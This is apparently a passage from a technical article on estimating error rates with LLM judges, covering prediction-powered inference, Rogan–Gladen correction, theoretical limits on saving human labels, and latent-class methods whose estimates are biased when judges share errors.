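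This ordering holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that with a large random sample and a judge better than chance, prediction-powered inference never gives a wider interval than Rogan–Gladen. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as any method can be, and fitting all three unknowns by maximum likelihood is equally precise.

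They also tried the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the pairs. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned version, 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain one and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. But by the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human labels in the sample would alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges don't seem to have helped here.

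In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend Rogan–Gladen and worked out when it beats using the same labels for a plain human audit. The judge has to be accurate, and the share of bad outputs must not be too close to 0% or 100%. If the judge is right equally often on good and bad outputs, 90% accuracy is enough when between 17% and 83% of outputs are bad. When 4.5% are bad, as in the passed pool, the judge needs to be about 96% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

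Rogan–Gladen's one real advantage is that it can use human labels from a different set of outputs. If the generator improves and fewer outputs are bad, older labels will bias prediction-powered inference, but Rogan–Gladen stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates don't change. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. An operator with 2,200 labels from an earlier audit, including 100 missed errors, could correct the judge's count for the next 8,950 passed outputs without any new labels. The standard error would be about 0.86 points, slightly lower than the tuned version's with 400 new labels.

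However, a better generator tends to make errors that are harder to notice, so the judge's sensitivity may well fall. I would use old labels this way only if I also had a small new random sample to check them against. Ameur and colleagues similarly recommend a random human audit as the default.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving from a judge depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its labels and the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make a random sample of human labels worth more than

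$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its size, however many outputs the judge labels. In the example *ρ*² is about 0.25, so 400 human labels are worth at most about 530.

Their main result is that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the generator is at its task. A judge then saves at most half of the human labels. To see why, suppose the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. Some simple counting shows that at least half of its flags must then be false alarms. The best such a judge can do is to flag every bad output and an equal number of good ones, which gives

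$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2u}{2(1-u)}$$

and this is always below one half.

The limit is hard to avoid in a passed pool because 95.5% of the outputs are good. A judge that called every output good would be right 95.5% of the time and save no labels. The judge in the example is right 95.9% of the time, which makes it slightly too accurate for the theorem to apply, but it saves only a quarter of the labels. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that make fewer mistakes. To reduce the number of human labels needed to a tenth, a judge would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as there are bad outputs, which here means being wrong on less than 0.9% of the pool.

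In their experiments with models from 2024, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar gain, with 100 human labels plus a model judge being as informative as about 143 to 157 human labels without one. The judge's labels alone gave an interval less than half as wide, but it usually missed the true value.

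The limit assumes that the operator samples uniformly and that judging is about as hard as the task itself. The saving can be larger if checking is much easier for a specialised judge than answering is for the generator. Stratified sampling can also help a little, but the same formula applies within each stratum.

When human labels are very scarce, accepting a small bias can be worth the reduction in noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a range. The ranges are calculated from the human labels, and each should contain the true rate with 75% probability. If the judge flagged 9 of 18 known errors, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 37% and 63%.

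The ranges are tighter when there are more labels. At best, the method lowered the average squared error by about 9%, which is like having 10% more labels, and a version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by about 30%. Limits that exclude the true error rates introduce a bias.

### Estimating error rates without a reference standard

*Latent-class* methods use no human labels. They infer both the true status of each output and the checkers' error rates from how often several checkers agree. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. A common form of it first treats the majority verdict on each output as true and calculates each checker's error rates from those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is bad, and repeats these two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

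Hui and Walter's version, from medical testing, needs only two tests, both used on the same two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors must be independent among infected animals and among uninfected ones.

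With two tests, the chance that both are positive is

$$P(+,+) = t_1t_2\,b + f_1f_2\,(1-b)$$

where *b* is the share infected, and *t* and *f* are each test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. One population gives three independent equations of this kind for five unknowns, which is too few. A second population adds three equations but only one unknown, so there are six of each. Three tests on a single population also give enough equations, with seven for seven unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general rule for how many populations a given number of tests requires.

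A pipeline could easily supply the data, using its checker and two model judges as the three tests. But the assumption of independent errors is a poor one for models that make many of the same mistakes.

Suppose the checker and both judges each miss 40% of the 1,000 bad outputs and reject 5% of the good ones. The table shows what the three-test method would estimate from unlimited data:

| How the three models' errors are related | Estimated false-negative rate |
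|---|---|
| Independent | 40% |
| Misses have a correlation of 0.3 | 21% |
| 300 of the bad outputs look good to all three | 16% |
| All three reject the same 450 good outputs | 18% |

In the third row, no model can distinguish 300 of the bad outputs from good ones, so each model rejects only 5% of them, or 15, the same rate as for good outputs. To have an overall miss rate of 40%, each model must catch 585 of the other 700 bad outputs. The verdicts are then the same as if there were 700 bad outputs and 9,300 good ones, and the method gives an estimate of 115 misses in 700, or about 16%, for each model. Adding more models with the same blind spot would not change this estimate.

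In the last row, the models miss errors independently but share their false alarms. When all three reject a good output, the method usually counts it as a bad output that all three caught, so the checker again looks better than it is. As with capture-recapture, the checker can instead look worse than it is if the models look for different things, but with several language models, shared errors are the more likely problem.

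Medical tests can also make correlated errors. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out that severe infections are easier for every test to detect, and that tests which work by the same mechanism tend to fail together. In their simulations, models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased estimates of error rates. They recommend models that allow for dependence even when it may be slight, since these lose little precision. But their simulated data included one test that worked differently and was independent of the other four. A pipeline would need a similarly independent check, such as an executed test or an expert.

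*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tries a similar correction for repeated verdicts from one language model. It found strong correlation between the repeats under every model and prompt it examined, and the ordinary latent-class model gave biased estimates and understated their uncertainty. Adding one term for the correlation helps, but no such term makes it possible to detect errors that the language model accepts as readily as good outputs.

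The output of Dawid and Skene's method doesn't show when all the judges agree on a wrong answer, because it looks just as certain as when they agree on the right one. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the method was no more accurate overall than a simple majority vote.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that, without assumptions about how the models' errors depend on each other, agreement alone can't narrow down the share of bad outputs, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The panel's pattern of verdicts might be the same for good outputs as for bad ones. The verdicts would then look the same whatever the share of bad outputs, and no data could rule this out. Assuming that bad outputs get at least as many rejections as good ones doesn't help, because the two patterns could still be equal.

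Even a rough outside measurement of the judge's accuracy helps. If human labels show that the judge flags at least 40% of the errors in the passed pool and clears at least 97% of the good outputs, then a flagged share of 4.15% means that between 1.2% and 10.4% of passed outputs are bad. If the checker caught 600 errors, its false-negative rate is between 15% and 61%. This range holds however the checker's and the judge's mistakes are related. Labeling more of the errors that the checker passed would narrow it.
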